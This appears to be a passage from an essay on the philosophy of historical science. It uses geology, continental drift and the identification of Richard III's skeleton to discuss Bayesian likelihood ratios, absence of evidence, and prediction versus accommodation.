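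Evidence that looks like a smoking gun can also turn out to be mistaken. In 2002 Cleland cited growing support for the idea that another impact had caused the even larger extinction at the end of the Permian period. The main evidence was gas, apparently from space, trapped inside carbon molecules in the rock. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the result, and most geologists now think volcanic eruptions in Siberia caused the extinction.

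Turner makes two further objections in a later paper. The first is that some discoveries are patterns in large sets of data, with no single decisive trace. After mass extinctions, for instance, animals in the fossil record tend to be smaller than before. Palaeontologists call this the Lilliput effect, and no single fossil could show it. Cleland says that a smoking gun may consist of a large and varied body of evidence, but Turner thinks that calling a pattern in thousands of fossils a smoking gun stretches the phrase beyond recognition.

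For one-off events, this dispute is mostly about a phrase. The Lilliput effect is a generalisation about several extinctions, but a pattern that concerns a single event, such as the sudden end of the ammonites, can still favour one explanation over another.

Turner also objects that Cleland leaves out models, which researchers often use to study the past. In the 1960s the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko built a model in which spreading ice reflects more sunlight, which cools the Earth and makes the ice spread further. His model helped inspire the hypothesis that the whole planet once froze over. Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, uses the same hypothesis to show how models can mislead. Early simulations suggested that a frozen Earth could never thaw, because the modellers had left out the carbon dioxide that volcanoes would keep releasing.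 A model can show that an event was possible and what traces it should have left, but researchers still have to find those traces.

### Where repetition comes in

Scientists need some general knowledge to interpret any of these traces. Jeffares (2008) argues in *Testing times* that historical scientists rely on regularities and can test them. Shocked quartz is evidence of an impact only because geologists have examined many craters and volcanoes and found it only at the craters. The fern spores suggest a disaster because botanists have watched ferns grow back after recent disasters.

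According to Turner, Cleland answers that using a generalisation is different from testing one. Scientists may establish by experiment how much pressure it takes to fracture quartz, then use the result to investigate a single event. This seems right, and it is compatible with what Jeffares says. Frequentists are also partly right, because repeated observations of the connection between a kind of event and a kind of trace support the conclusion. But, as with Mayo's scales, scientists don't need to have seen the event itself more than once.

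### When nothing turns up

If events usually leave many traces, finding none should count against an event having happened. Yet a well-known saying is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, follows it back to Victorian arguments about how boulders had ended up far from the rocks they came from. Dugald Bell, a geologist among the first to use the saying, didn't always follow it. Some of his contemporaries thought that the sea had once covered the land and that floating ice had dropped the boulders. Bell replied in 1897 that the sea would have left traces in "innumerable localities all over the country", and there were hardly any.

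Sober's Bayesian analysis explains why Bell was entitled to argue this way. Failing to find a trace is strong evidence against an event only if we would very probably have found one had the event happened. Suppose the geologist thinks there is a 10% probability that a tsunami struck the coast, then drills into the marsh and finds no sand. On the earlier figures, the probability of finding no sand is 10% if a tsunami struck and 99% if it didn't, so the probability that one struck falls to about 1%. But if later storms would have washed away most such layers, the probability of finding sand after a tsunami might be only 5%. Finding no sand would then lower the probability of a tsunami only from 10% to 9.6%.

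Alvarez and colleagues had a good argument of this kind against the supernova. A star that exploded close enough to supply the iridium should also have supplied plutonium-244, which decays so slowly that more than half of it would still be there. They looked for it and found none. Failing to find a crater would have been only weak evidence against a meteorite impact, because the meteorite would most probably have landed in the sea, and much of the ocean floor from that time has since sunk into the Earth.

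Brewer considers the harder case of when plate tectonics began. Geologists' answers range from over 4 billion to less than 1 billion years ago. Robert Stern favours a late start for the present episode, partly because older rocks seem to include no blueschist, which forms where one plate slides under another. Two other kinds of rock that indicate moving plates are also missing or very rare. Stern argues that all three would have survived if they had formed. Erosion should affect them differently, yet they become more and less common together, so erosion probably doesn't determine how much of each remains. Stern's critics reply that the Earth used to be hotter, so moving plates may not have made blueschist or may have quickly destroyed it.

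Brewer argues that geologists should treat such an absence as evidence even when they had little hope of finding anything, because doing so leads them to investigate how these rocks form and survive. This is good advice about what to study, but it doesn't make the absence stronger evidence. If geologists learn that old blueschist would have survived, its absence will be strong evidence for the same reason that Bell's missing traces of the sea are.

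A trace that is found is weak evidence for one explanation if rival explanations would have produced it too. A land bridge would also have left Wegener's *Mesosaurus* fossils, so finding a hundred more would have added little support for continental drift. The magnetic stripes had no such rival explanation. Turner suggests comparing explanations by their likelihoods, which for the iridium clearly favour an impact over an epidemic.

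## Can the strength of such evidence be turned into a probability?

Sykes's ten earthquakes are the easiest part of the evidence for continental drift to put into numbers. For each fracture zone, Wilson had predicted which way the rock would slip, and it slipped that way all ten times. Suppose that a rival theory gives no reason to expect one direction rather than the other. On that theory the probability of each match is 1/2, and the probability of ten matches is

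(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

If Wilson was right, ten matches were almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is about 1,024. A sceptical geologist who gave Wilson's idea prior odds of 1:100 should now give it odds of 1,024:100. That is about 10:1, or a probability of 91%.

The rival theories that geologists actually held in the 1960s each implied a direction of movement. On the simple-offset theory the rock should have slipped the opposite way, and Manik Talwani and his colleagues had assumed that the main movement was up and down. Either theory could survive only if all ten of Sykes's results were mistakes. If Sykes got the direction wrong one time in 100, independently each time, the ratio against simple offset would be 99¹⁰, or about 1 followed by 20 zeros. Nobody should believe that ratio, because it depends on the mistakes being independent, and mistakes often have a common source.

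### Ten earthquakes or fewer?

We can multiply likelihood ratios only if, under each theory, one result gives no information about the next. Two of the ten earthquakes happened on the same fracture zone, near 8 degrees north. A fault that has slipped one way will probably slip the same way next time, whichever theory is true, so the pair is little more evidence than a single earthquake. Someone might also leave out the small earthquake on the Eltanin fracture zone, because Sykes had to assume part of the answer. Counting the pair as one and leaving out the Eltanin earthquake gives eight matches and a ratio of 256, which raises the sceptic's probability to 72% instead of 91%.

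A shared mistake could weaken the evidence more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something in Sykes's method would have produced ten matches whether or not Wilson was right. The probability of ten matches on the neutral theory is then 0.01 + 0.99/1,024, or about 0.011. The ratio drops from 1,024 to 91, and the sceptic ends at 48%. Analysing a hundred more earthquakes in the same way could not raise the ratio above 100, so someone would have to check the method itself to strengthen the evidence much further.

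Sykes did a good deal of this checking. Readings from four stations kept conflicting with those from nearby stations, as they would if the four recorded pushes as pulls. The network's data centre confirmed that three of them had this fault, and Sykes allowed for it. He also cited earthquakes in Nevada, Alaska and California where people could see how the ground had moved and the method had given the right answer.

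The evidence still had a weakness, because the pattern of pushes and pulls always fits two possible faults at right angles to each other. Most of the Atlantic readings, for instance, fitted either an east–west fault or a north–south fault slipping in the opposite sense. Sykes always chose the fault that ran along the fracture zone. He had good reasons, such as the way the earthquakes lined up along these zones, but all ten readings depended on this same judgement.

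The best protection against a shared mistake is that Wilson's theory required different directions of slip on different faults. On most of the fracture zones it required right-handed slip, meaning that someone standing on one side would see the other side move to the right. Where the ridge steps the other way, it required left-handed slip, so an error that made every fault look right-handed would have given the wrong answer there. But only two of the ten earthquakes were left-handed cases, and one of those, on the Eltanin zone, was doubtful, so ten matches out of ten gave less protection than they seem to.

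Wegener's odds of a million to one for six matches also depend on the matches being independent. If one rival hypothesis can explain several matches together, as a land bridge can explain any number of shared species, their combined odds are much lower than the product of their separate odds.

### From the faults to the continents

The 91% is the probability that Wilson was right about fracture zones, not that the continents moved. Faults of Wilson's kind can exist only if new sea floor is forming at the ridges, but new sea floor does not by itself prove drift. Suppose the sceptic thinks drift is 90% probable if Wilson is right and 5% probable if he is wrong. The earthquakes then raise the probability of drift from about 6% to 82%. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 76, rather than 1,024, because the link between the faults and the continents is uncertain.

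Some geologists accepted that the sea floor was spreading but explained it by an expanding Earth. Sudiro (2014), in *The Earth expansion theory and its transition from scientific hypothesis to pseudoscientific*, describes their view that the continents once fitted together on a smaller Earth and separated as it grew. When the magnetic stripes were newly discovered, these expansionists presented them as proof of their theory. Sudiro thinks expansion is thoroughly refuted, but he agrees that symmetrical spreading alone fits a growing Earth as well as one of constant size where old sea floor sinks back into the mantle.

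Suppose a geologist assigns a probability of 90% to fixed continents, 8% to drift on an Earth of constant size and 2% to expansion. If the stripes are 500 times as probable under either drift or expansion as under fixed continents, observing them changes the probabilities to about 2% for fixed continents, 79% for drift and 20% for expansion. Drift is still four times as probable as expansion because the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

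However, Africa and South America were once joined under both theories, so the probability of that claim has risen from 10% to 98%. Someone who only wants to know whether the continents were joined needs no more evidence, but finding out how they separated requires evidence that one theory explains better than the other.

There is plenty of evidence against an expanding Earth. In the Pacific, sea floor older than 50 million years is missing on the American side, while floor up to 180 million years old survives on the Asian side. This makes sense if the missing floor has sunk under the Americas, but if the Earth were expanding, both halves should have survived. Sudiro also argues that expansion would have opened the long cracks across the ridges into new ridges instead of making them slip sideways. If he is right, Sykes's earthquakes are also evidence against expansion.

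The size of the Earth is even better evidence. The more radical expansionists think its diameter was about 6,600 km roughly 200 million years ago, about half what it is now. The radius would have had to grow by an average of 15 mm a year since then, but modern measurements show no growth, to within about 0.2 mm a year. The magnetism of ancient rocks also suggests that the Earth was already about its present size 400 million years ago, which is evidence against the possible reply that it grew and then stopped.

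### Richard III's skeleton

Archaeology has an example of a one-off event whose probability has been fully worked out. Richard III of England died at the Battle of Bosworth in 1485, aged 32. His grave was in the church of the Grey Friars in Leicester, but over the centuries people forgot exactly where. In September 2012 archaeologists dug up a skeleton at what they believed was the site. In *Identification of the remains of King Richard III*, King, Gonzalez Fortes and colleagues (2014) calculated the probability that the skeleton was his.

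They started from the moment when someone had recognised the bones as human but nobody had examined them. The place and the type of grave already gave some reason to think the bones were Richard's. They judged that a reasonable prior probability could range from 1 in 40, for a sceptic, to 1 in 2 at most. They then calculated a likelihood ratio for each line of evidence, comparing "this is Richard" with "this is someone else".

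| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Radiocarbon date between 1456 and 1530 | 1.84 |
| Male, aged 30 to 34 | 5.25 |
| Severe scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine) | 212 |
| Wounds from around the time of death | 42 |
| Mitochondrial DNA matches a living relative | 478 |
| Y chromosome does not match living relatives | 0.16 |
| All the evidence together | 6.7 million |

The sceptic's odds go from 1:39 to about 170,000:1, a probability of 99.9994%. Someone who started at 1 in 2 reaches 99.99999%.

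Mitochondrial DNA passes from mothers to their children. Michael Ibsen, a living descendant of Richard's sister Anne through an unbroken line of women, had exactly the same sequence as the skeleton. The probability that no mutation would occur in the relevant stretch over 19 generations was 0.52. King and colleagues put the probability that a stranger would match at about 1 in 900, although they had found no match among more than 1,800 British samples. Dividing 0.52 by that probability gives the ratio of 478. A European database of 26,127 people had no match either. Using it would have raised the ratio to 6,847, but King and colleagues preferred the more cautious figure.

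The ratio for scoliosis relies on people who described Richard in his lifetime as having one shoulder higher than the other. Scoliosis can cause this, and so can two much rarer conditions. King and colleagues used how common each condition is to put the probability of scoliosis at 0.90 if the description was accurate. They then multiplied by 0.95 to allow for the chance that it wasn't.

The Y chromosome evidence counted against the skeleton being Richard's. The Y chromosome passes from father to son, so the team tested five living men who, on paper, descend in the male line from Richard's great-great-grandfather, Edward III. None of them matched the skeleton. If the skeleton is Richard's, at least one of 19 recorded fathers in the family tree was not the real father. Even with a low estimate of how often this happens, the probability of at least one such case in 19 is 16%. If the skeleton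 is someone else's, we would expect a mismatch anyway. So the ratio is 0.16, which divides the odds by about six. One of the five men also didn't match the other four, so a recorded father in this family was not the real father at some point in the last four generations.

Writing the numbers down shows that the failed DNA test, which sounds like a refutation, is much weaker than the evidence on the other side. The DNA evidence as a whole also matters less than one might expect. Its combined ratio of 79 would take the sceptic only to about 67%. The other evidence has a combined ratio of 85,000, mostly because of the spine and the wounds.

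King and colleagues multiplied the ratios because they thought it reasonable to treat the lines of evidence as independent. Some of the evidence may overlap. Young men are more likely than most people to die in battle, for example, so the wounds may partly repeat the evidence from age and sex. But the identification doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If we ignore the wounds completely, the sceptic's probability is still 99.98%, and if we also ignore the scoliosis, it is 95%.

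A relative of Richard's would be harder to rule out than a stranger. The ratio of 478 applies to a stranger, but a man related to Richard through women would probably have had the same mitochondrial DNA, so the ratio against him would be close to 1. *Case closed*, in Maclean's, reports that Kevin Schürer, who co-wrote the paper, traced 184 possible relatives and ruled out all but one, a knight called Robert Eure. Eure may have died abroad, and there is no evidence that he was at Bosworth or had scoliosis.

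Researchers can't always rule out the relatives. President Thomas Jefferson enslaved Sally Hemings, and tests on living descendants showed that either he or his brother Randolph was the father of her son Eston. *Forensic use of Y-chromosome DNA* notes that the Y chromosome can't distinguish between the brothers. The match is therefore strong evidence against an unrelated father, but not against Randolph.

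### Where the likelihoods come from

The likelihoods in these cases rest largely on repeated observation of things other than the event itself. In Richard's case, the mutation rate comes from a study that found 10 mutations in 327 generations, the rarity of the DNA comes from a database, and the figure for mistaken paternity comes from other families' records. Geologists could date the magnetic stripes because they had dated many lavas on land, and Sykes could trust his method because it had worked on other earthquakes.

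This goes a long way towards meeting the frequentists' demand for something to count.

There are important exceptions, because a likelihood can come from logic alone, as Wesley Salmon points out in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*. If the planets go round the sun, as Copernicus thought, Venus should show a wide range of phases, from a thin crescent to an almost full disc. In Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, it should always look like a crescent. Galileo saw the wide range through his telescope. That observation had a probability of 1 on Copernicus's theory and 0 on Ptolemy's, and nobody had to count anything to get those numbers. Wilson's prediction also followed from geometry. People still needed experience with telescopes and seismographs to trust the observations.

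The 1/2 for the neutral rival came from the principle of indifference, so it doesn't rest on counting either. That principle is fairly safe for a choice between left and right, but it wouldn't help us work out how well two coastlines should fit by chance.

Other numbers are judgements. Nobody has counted how often fifteenth-century writers were wrong about a king's shoulders, so the 0.95 is a guess. This matters little here, because lowering it to 0.5 would only reduce the ratio for scoliosis from 212 to about 112. The prior of 1 in 40 is also a judgement. Salmon would like priors to be estimates of how often similar hypotheses have succeeded, but he admits that it would be "preposterous" to expect exact values from the arguments scientists use.

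Much more of the evidence for continental drift is of this kind. We have no database of planets with fixed continents to show how often coasts, fossils and mountain belts match across an ocean. Geologists can give good reasons why such matches would be very surprising if the continents were fixed, but a ratio of 50 and a ratio of 5,000 might both be defensible. This is why the skeleton has a published probability that we can check line by line, while any exact figure for the continents is partly a matter of choice.

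### Theories that nobody has thought of

The hypothesis that the skeleton is someone else's, not Richard III's, is fairly manageable, because we can use population statistics to estimate what someone else's bones and DNA would be like. The alternative to a scientific theory is harder, because it includes the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the theories so far is right. Salmon calls the probability of the evidence on the catch-all "totally intractable". To estimate it, we would have to guess the future history of science.

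In 1831, for example, physicists were arguing over whether light consisted of waves or particles. David Brewster drew attention to the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that has passed through certain gases. Neither theory could explain them. Quantum physics later did, but no one in 1831 could have said how probable the lines were under a theory that didn't exist yet.

Salmon's remedy is to compare only theories that people have actually proposed. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and evidence E,

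P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)].

The catch-all has dropped out, because it would affect both theories' probabilities by the same factor.

Salmon gives up the probability of any single theory. If one theory is ten times as probable as its rival, their probabilities might be 91% and 9%, but they might just as well be 10% and 1%, with the other 89% going to theories nobody has thought of. He accepts this because he thinks scientists are normally choosing between theories and don't need to judge one in isolation.

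Darrell Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that there is no obvious connection between a theory's doing better than its known rivals and its being true. He imagines archaeologists in 1850 who have never heard of rabbits, because a virus wiped them out in ancient times. They find the art of a lost civilisation and conclude that its people revered ducks. Then someone digs up the remains of a rabbit, and the archaeologists realise that the pictures could just as well show rabbits. The pictures are the same as before, but if rabbits were as plausible a subject as ducks, the duck theory has lost about half its probability.

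The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended giving the catch-all a fairly high prior because scientists have often had to choose between theories before anyone had thought of the right one. This is sensible advice about theories, but it has less force against the claim that Africa and South America were once joined, because that claim would also be true under many of the theories nobody has thought of. Geologists replaced Wegener's tidal forces with Holmes's circulating rock and then with plate tectonics, but they kept the claim that the continents had been joined. An unknown theory in which the claim is false would have to explain the stripes, the earthquakes, the fossils under the sea floor and the satellite measurements, all without the Atlantic ever having opened. We can't rule out such a theory, but there seems to be little reason to give it more than a very small probability.

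Some philosophers have been willing to include unknown theories when assigning a probability. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reconstructs how astronomers responded to evidence that the moon was very slowly speeding up. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained this, but in the nineteenth century John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that effects such as tidal friction, which slows the Earth's rotation, were too small to matter.

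Dorling calculated that the astronomers had reacted much as Bayes' rule would require, in reply to philosophers who had used episodes like this to argue that scientists are dogmatic. He gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 90% and the assumption about friction 60%, and assigned only 1/50 of the probability of Newton's rivals to theories that could explain the result without friction. With these numbers, the result lowers the probability of Newton's theory only to 89.7%, but lowers that of the assumption to 0.3%.

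Dorling calls his inputs "best guesses" at how astronomers would have bet, based on what they wrote and his feeling for the period. The 1/50 includes an allowance for unknown rivals, the kind of number that Salmon thinks nobody can estimate. Dorling therefore tried other values. If the astronomers had been 99% sure that friction didn't matter, the probability of Newton's theory would have fallen to 75%, and the probability of the assumption would still have fallen more.

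The 1/50 matters much more in that case, though. If half the rivals' probability had belonged to theories that could explain the result, Newton's theory would have ended at about 15%. So Dorling shows that the astronomers could have been reasonable, given credences they might well have had, but not that they had those credences. He also chose the numbers knowing how the astronomers had reacted.

### How far can evidence take us?

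Likelihood ratios in the thousands or millions are ordinary, though they may look suspicious. Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. Before he speaks, the odds that a given person is called Mark Xu are perhaps 1 to a million. Afterwards, the listener would probably accept a bet at 20:1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". Hearing him say his name therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Xu concludes that extraordinary evidence may be more common than people think, and that working through Bayes' rule explicitly may bias them towards middling probabilities.

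This suggests that a low prior need not make a claim about the distant past hopeless, since odds of 1:100 against Wilson are small next to a ratio of 20 million. But the listener can be confident only if no other explanation for what Xu said is likely. If Xu had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister of Singapore, the listener might well have suspected a joke, even though that name is no less probable in advance than many others.

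In a comment on Xu's post, Marcello Herreshoff adds that it is much easier to make an improbable claim worth taking seriously than to make it nearly certain. If 1 person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence, even the most careful inspection of a licence can't make anyone more than about 99.9% sure who they are talking to. The forgery has the same effect as a shared mistake in Sykes's method.

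The same limit applies to the 99.9994% for Richard III. King and colleagues repeated their DNA work in separate laboratories and checked that nobody who had handled the bones had matching DNA. Even if the DNA work were wrong, the other evidence alone would bring the sceptic's probability above 99.9%. But at odds of 170,000:1, the main risk is something the calculation left out, such as an unrecorded relative with a crooked spine who died in the same battle. Nobody has shown that the total probability of such oversights is below 1 in 170,000, so "well over 99%" is easier to defend than 99.9994%.

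## Does evidence count for more when it was predicted?

Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for a fact is the same whether people learned the fact before or after someone thought of the hypotheses. Yet confirmed predictions seem to have persuaded geologists much more than facts they already knew. According to Iseda, in *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, most American geologists still believed in fixed continents until the winter of 1966, when much of Wegener's evidence was half a century old. Opinion swung within months, after data on magnetic stripes and earthquakes had matched the predictions of Vine, Matthews and Wilson.

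Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone fitted the theory to it afterwards. Philosophers call this fitting accommodation. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a nineteenth-century dispute over the question between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that it was strange for scientists to make much of them.

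Karl Popper gave more weight to predicted evidence because he distrusted theories, such as Freud's, that people could adjust afterwards to explain anything. He thought a confirmation should count only if it came from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail if we hadn't known the theory. He thought success allowed us to accept a theory for the time being, but didn't make it probable. Imre Lakatos applied a similar test to what he called research programmes, series of theories that share a core and differ in the assumptions around it. Scientists may change these assumptions to explain an awkward result, but the change should also lead them to predict something new. Someone who proposes another land bridge whenever two continents turn out to share another fossil, and predicts nothing else from it, fails this test.

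Popper and Lakatos counted a fact as new if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. By that definition, the motion of Mercury's orbit was not new evidence for general relativity. The orbit slowly turns, slightly faster than Newton's theory implies, and astronomers had known this for over half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his theory gives the right figure. Physicists still found it very strong evidence. Elie Zahar and John Worrall therefore counted even a long-known fact as new if nobody had used it to build the theory. Critics objected that this makes the support for a theory depend on what its author was thinking.

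### Room to adjust

Worrall later judged evidence by whether the theorist needed it, rather than whether the theorist happened to use it. Most theories have a core and some adjustable numbers, called free parameters. In the wave theory of light, the core is the claim that light is a wave, and the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp is a free parameter. Physicists can work out that wavelength by shining the lamp through two slits and measuring the bands of light and dark. The bands will then fit the theory, but only because the physicists chose the wavelength to make them fit, so they give no reason to think that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that pattern supports the core, because nobody had to adjust anything to fit it.

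By this standard, the symmetry of the Eltanin-19 profile is excellent evidence for sea-floor spreading, because it follows from the theory at any speed, as long as the floor moves equally fast on both sides. The speed of 4.5 cm a year is a free parameter, which Pitman and Heirtzler estimated from the stripes themselves. They needed one dated stripe to set it, so that stripe alone is not evidence for the theory, but the other dated stripes are, because the same speed had to fit them all.

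Some philosophers have gone further and denied that a fact can ever support a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued that such a fact never had a chance of refuting the theory. Mayo's counterexample is the average of a class's exam scores, calculated by adding up the scores and dividing by the number of students. This method guarantees a figure that fits the scores, whatever they are, but a wrong average wouldn't fit them, so we can be sure of the average without having predicted it.

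So accommodation isn't always weak, but it often is, and Colin Howson used Bayes' rule to show why. Suppose two theories start out at 20% each. The first implies that some quantity is 5. The second allows any whole number from 1 to 10 and gives no reason to prefer one, so each version starts at 2%. Someone measures the quantity and gets 5. People can now set the second theory to 5 so that it fits perfectly, but that version is still only a tenth as probable as the first theory, however old the measurement is.

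Keynes had already given a related explanation of why prediction looks impressive. He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before they see the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis. If the hypothesis was only a guess, he thought, proposing it before seeing the data adds no support.

### Calling twenty tosses

Patrick Maher's example is harder to explain away. Someone tosses a coin 99 times and gets a jumble of heads and tails. One person watches, writes down the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person wrote down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 have all been correct. Both predict heads for the last toss, but nearly everyone would trust the second person's prediction more.

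Maher's explanation is that the successful predictor probably has a reliable method. Suppose one person in a million can foresee coin tosses and everyone else guesses. A guesser's chance of calling 20 tosses correctly is (1/2)²⁰, also about one in a million. So if someone calls 20 tosses correctly, the odds that they have a method are about even, and the probability that their next call is right is about 76%. After 99 correct calls, the next one is practically certain to be right. The person who copied the results down would have a correct list with or without a method, so the list is no evidence that they can foresee the next toss, and their call has about a 50% chance of being right.

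This largely explains the puzzle. In Maher's example, we learn how the tosses landed and that someone named the results without seeing them, and Bayes' rule can take account of both facts. The date of the prediction matters only because it is evidence about the forecaster.

Marc Lange altered the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The person who only watched now seems just as trustworthy as the predictor about the 100th toss, since anyone can see the pattern. A predictor's success is most informative when we can't see for ourselves what connects the theory's claims.

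Roger White and Eric Barnes also argue that the advantage of prediction is indirect. White compares a theorist to an archer whose aim may be good or bad. If a theory fits a fact it wasn't designed to fit, that is evidence that the theorist aims well, and so that the rest of the theory is on target. He thinks even a fully informed scientist learns something from this, because nobody knows exactly how reliable our instruments and ways of weighing evidence are. Barnes argues that a respected scientist who is prepared to endorse a theory before the evidence comes in presumably has reasons for doing so. If the prediction comes true, it supports those reasons as well as the theory.

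These accounts explain why it seems so bad to lie about having made a prediction. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) discusses a scientist who pretends to predict results she already has. The results are genuine, but she has in effect faked some evidence about her own reliability. Ordinary people seem to reason this way too. *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?* reports an experiment with a medical scenario, which found tentative evidence that people favour a theory that predicted the facts and think the doctor who proposed it more reliable.

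A successful forecaster may also just be lucky. If a million people each guess 20 coin tosses, we should expect about one of them to get every toss right, and we will hear about that person. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, similarly argues that because scientists compete over long periods and make many attempts, some false theories will have impressive successes. This is a fair concern about science in general, but it applies only weakly to Wilson's prediction about transform faults. Iseda notes that Wilson had worked on three rival theories of the Earth at the same time, but that is far fewer than the million guesses in the example. And because his prediction follows from geometry that anyone can check, we have little need to ask how reliable he was.

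### A curve through four drill holes

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), argue that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is risky because measurements always contain some error. A good theory should therefore miss most of them by a little. Someone who makes a theory fit every point exactly has also fitted the errors, which statisticians call overfitting.

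The drilling in the South Atlantic gives a convenient example. Take the fossil ages from the four sites nearest the ridge and try to work out the age at site 20, further out. One geologist assumes a constant speed and uses a straight line,

age = a × distance,

with one adjustable number. Another uses a curve,

age = a × distance + b × distance² + c × distance³ + d × distance⁴,

with four. Both give an age of zero at the crest, as they should. If each geologist chooses the numbers that best fit the four nearest sites, they get these ages, in millions of years:

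| Site | Distance from the ridge (km) | Fossils | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 221 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 15 | 422 | 24 | 21 | 24 |
| 14 | 745 | 38 | 37 | 38 |
| 19 | 1,010 | 49 | 51 | 49 |
| 20 (not used) | 1,303 | 67 | 65 | 91 |

The curve exactly matches the ages its author already knew, but it is off by 24 million years where the age was unknown to its author. If the second geologist had seen all five ages, a curve with five adjustable numbers would have fitted them all, and the fit would not have revealed the problem.

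There is a way to spot the problem without a new hole. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that we can estimate how well a type of formula will predict new data by calculating

log P(data | best-fitting version) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable numbers. Suppose the fossil ages are typically wrong by about 2 million years. Leaving out a constant that is the same for both, the line scores −1.4 − 1 = −2.4 and the curve scores 0 − 4 = −4, so the line is the better bet. But if the ages were typically wrong by only 1 million years, the line's misses would be harder to excuse and the curve would score higher. People often don't know how large their errors are, which is a good reason to hold some data back.

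Hitchcock and Sober think that learning who predicted what adds nothing when we have both formulas and can calculate their scores. It becomes useful when we don't know what the theories are or how people built them. If we hear only that Penny predicted the later data and Annie fitted all of it, we have more reason to suspect Annie of overfitting.

### Facts that everyone already knew

Most of Wegener's evidence was old when he used it. Bayesians have surprising difficulty in explaining how old evidence can support a new theory at all, as Clark Glymour pointed out in a chapter from 1980, *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*. If everyone already knows a fact E, then P(E) = 1. A fact that is certain is still certain if we suppose that a theory T is true, so P(E | T) = 1 as well. Bayes' rule then gives

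P(T | E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T),

and the fact has done nothing for the theory. It hardly helps to say that nobody is ever completely certain. If we are 99% sure of E, and T implies it, a theory at 10% rises only to 10.1%. On this reckoning, Einstein gained nothing from Mercury's orbit, and Wegener gained nothing from *Mesosaurus*.

One reply is to use the credence we would have had in the fact if we hadn't known it. This is easy with a coin, because we can use our credence from just before the toss. Glymour objects that there is seldom such a moment in science. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a noticeably larger figure around 1890. Both had used a mathematical shortcut that might have produced the whole discrepancy, and Eric Doolittle didn't confirm Newcomb's figure by a different method until 1912. It isn't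 clear which of these years a physicist in 1915 should have gone back to. If scientists had to do this properly, most would know too little history to judge their own evidence.

Another reply, which Daniel Garber worked out, is that Einstein did learn something new in 1915. He already knew how Mercury moved, but he had just discovered that his theory implied it, and this discovery raised the theory's probability. Glymour thinks this is nearly right. He agrees that what matters is a connection between the fact and the theory, but doubts that the connection is simply that the theory implies the fact, and thinks degrees of belief have little to do with it.

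For decades Howson defended the view that probabilities are credences, and he long favoured the reply about what we would have believed. Mayo reports in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) that he gave up that year and called the problem "deceptively simple but actually intractable" for the credence view. The statistician Bill Jefferys, commenting on Mayo's post, sees no problem. He says P(E) means nothing until we state what we take for granted, and that the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis doesn't depend on when anyone learned the evidence.

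Jefferys's answer works well for evidential probability. A geologist holding a drill core knows it contains sand, but she can still ask how probable the sand would be if no tsunami had struck. The answer works less well for credence. Her credence in the sand is already 100%, so she has to pretend not to know about it and decide what else to pretend not to know. This is a real problem for anyone who thinks probabilities are only credences, but it gives geologists no reason to ignore Wegener's fossils.

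Evidence can even be better because it is old. Mayo thinks Mercury's orbit was better evidence for Einstein's theory because astronomers had known about it for so long and had found only contrived explanations. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that people are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data that a theorist accommodated than data the theorist predicted. Stauder and Bollinger apparently hadn't noticed the pattern, so their earthquake solutions are a reassuring check on Sykes's for the same reason.

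### Can a claim about the past predict anything?

Cleland (2011) thinks prediction plays only a small part in the study of single past events. In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, she points out that the Alvarezes found their iridium by accident. Even today, she says, nobody could deduce an iridium layer from the claim that a huge meteorite struck the Earth. The meteorite might have contained little iridium, later processes might have scattered it, or the few exposed rocks of the right age might be unrepresentative. Geologists have taken seriously the idea that an impact caused the Permian extinction, although they have found no such layer from that time.

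Peter Ward said he was testing a prediction when he looked for ammonites just below the clay, but Cleland calls the prediction a "vague prognostication" that there were probably suitable fossils somewhere on Earth. Ward didn't give up the impact hypothesis when he failed to find them in Spain, and the ammonites he found in France would have counted just as much if he had come across them by chance. Cleland thinks scientists mainly use such forecasts to decide where to look.

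She gives a similar account of the hypothesis that ice once covered the whole planet. Some geologists expected that rain and rivers would have stopped during the freeze, so no sediment would have formed. In 2002 a team found layers of sediment among the glacial debris in rocks of the right age in Oman. Supporters of the hypothesis didn't abandon it. The expectation had come from climate models with many uncertain assumptions, and the supporters had never agreed on how completely the Earth had frozen.

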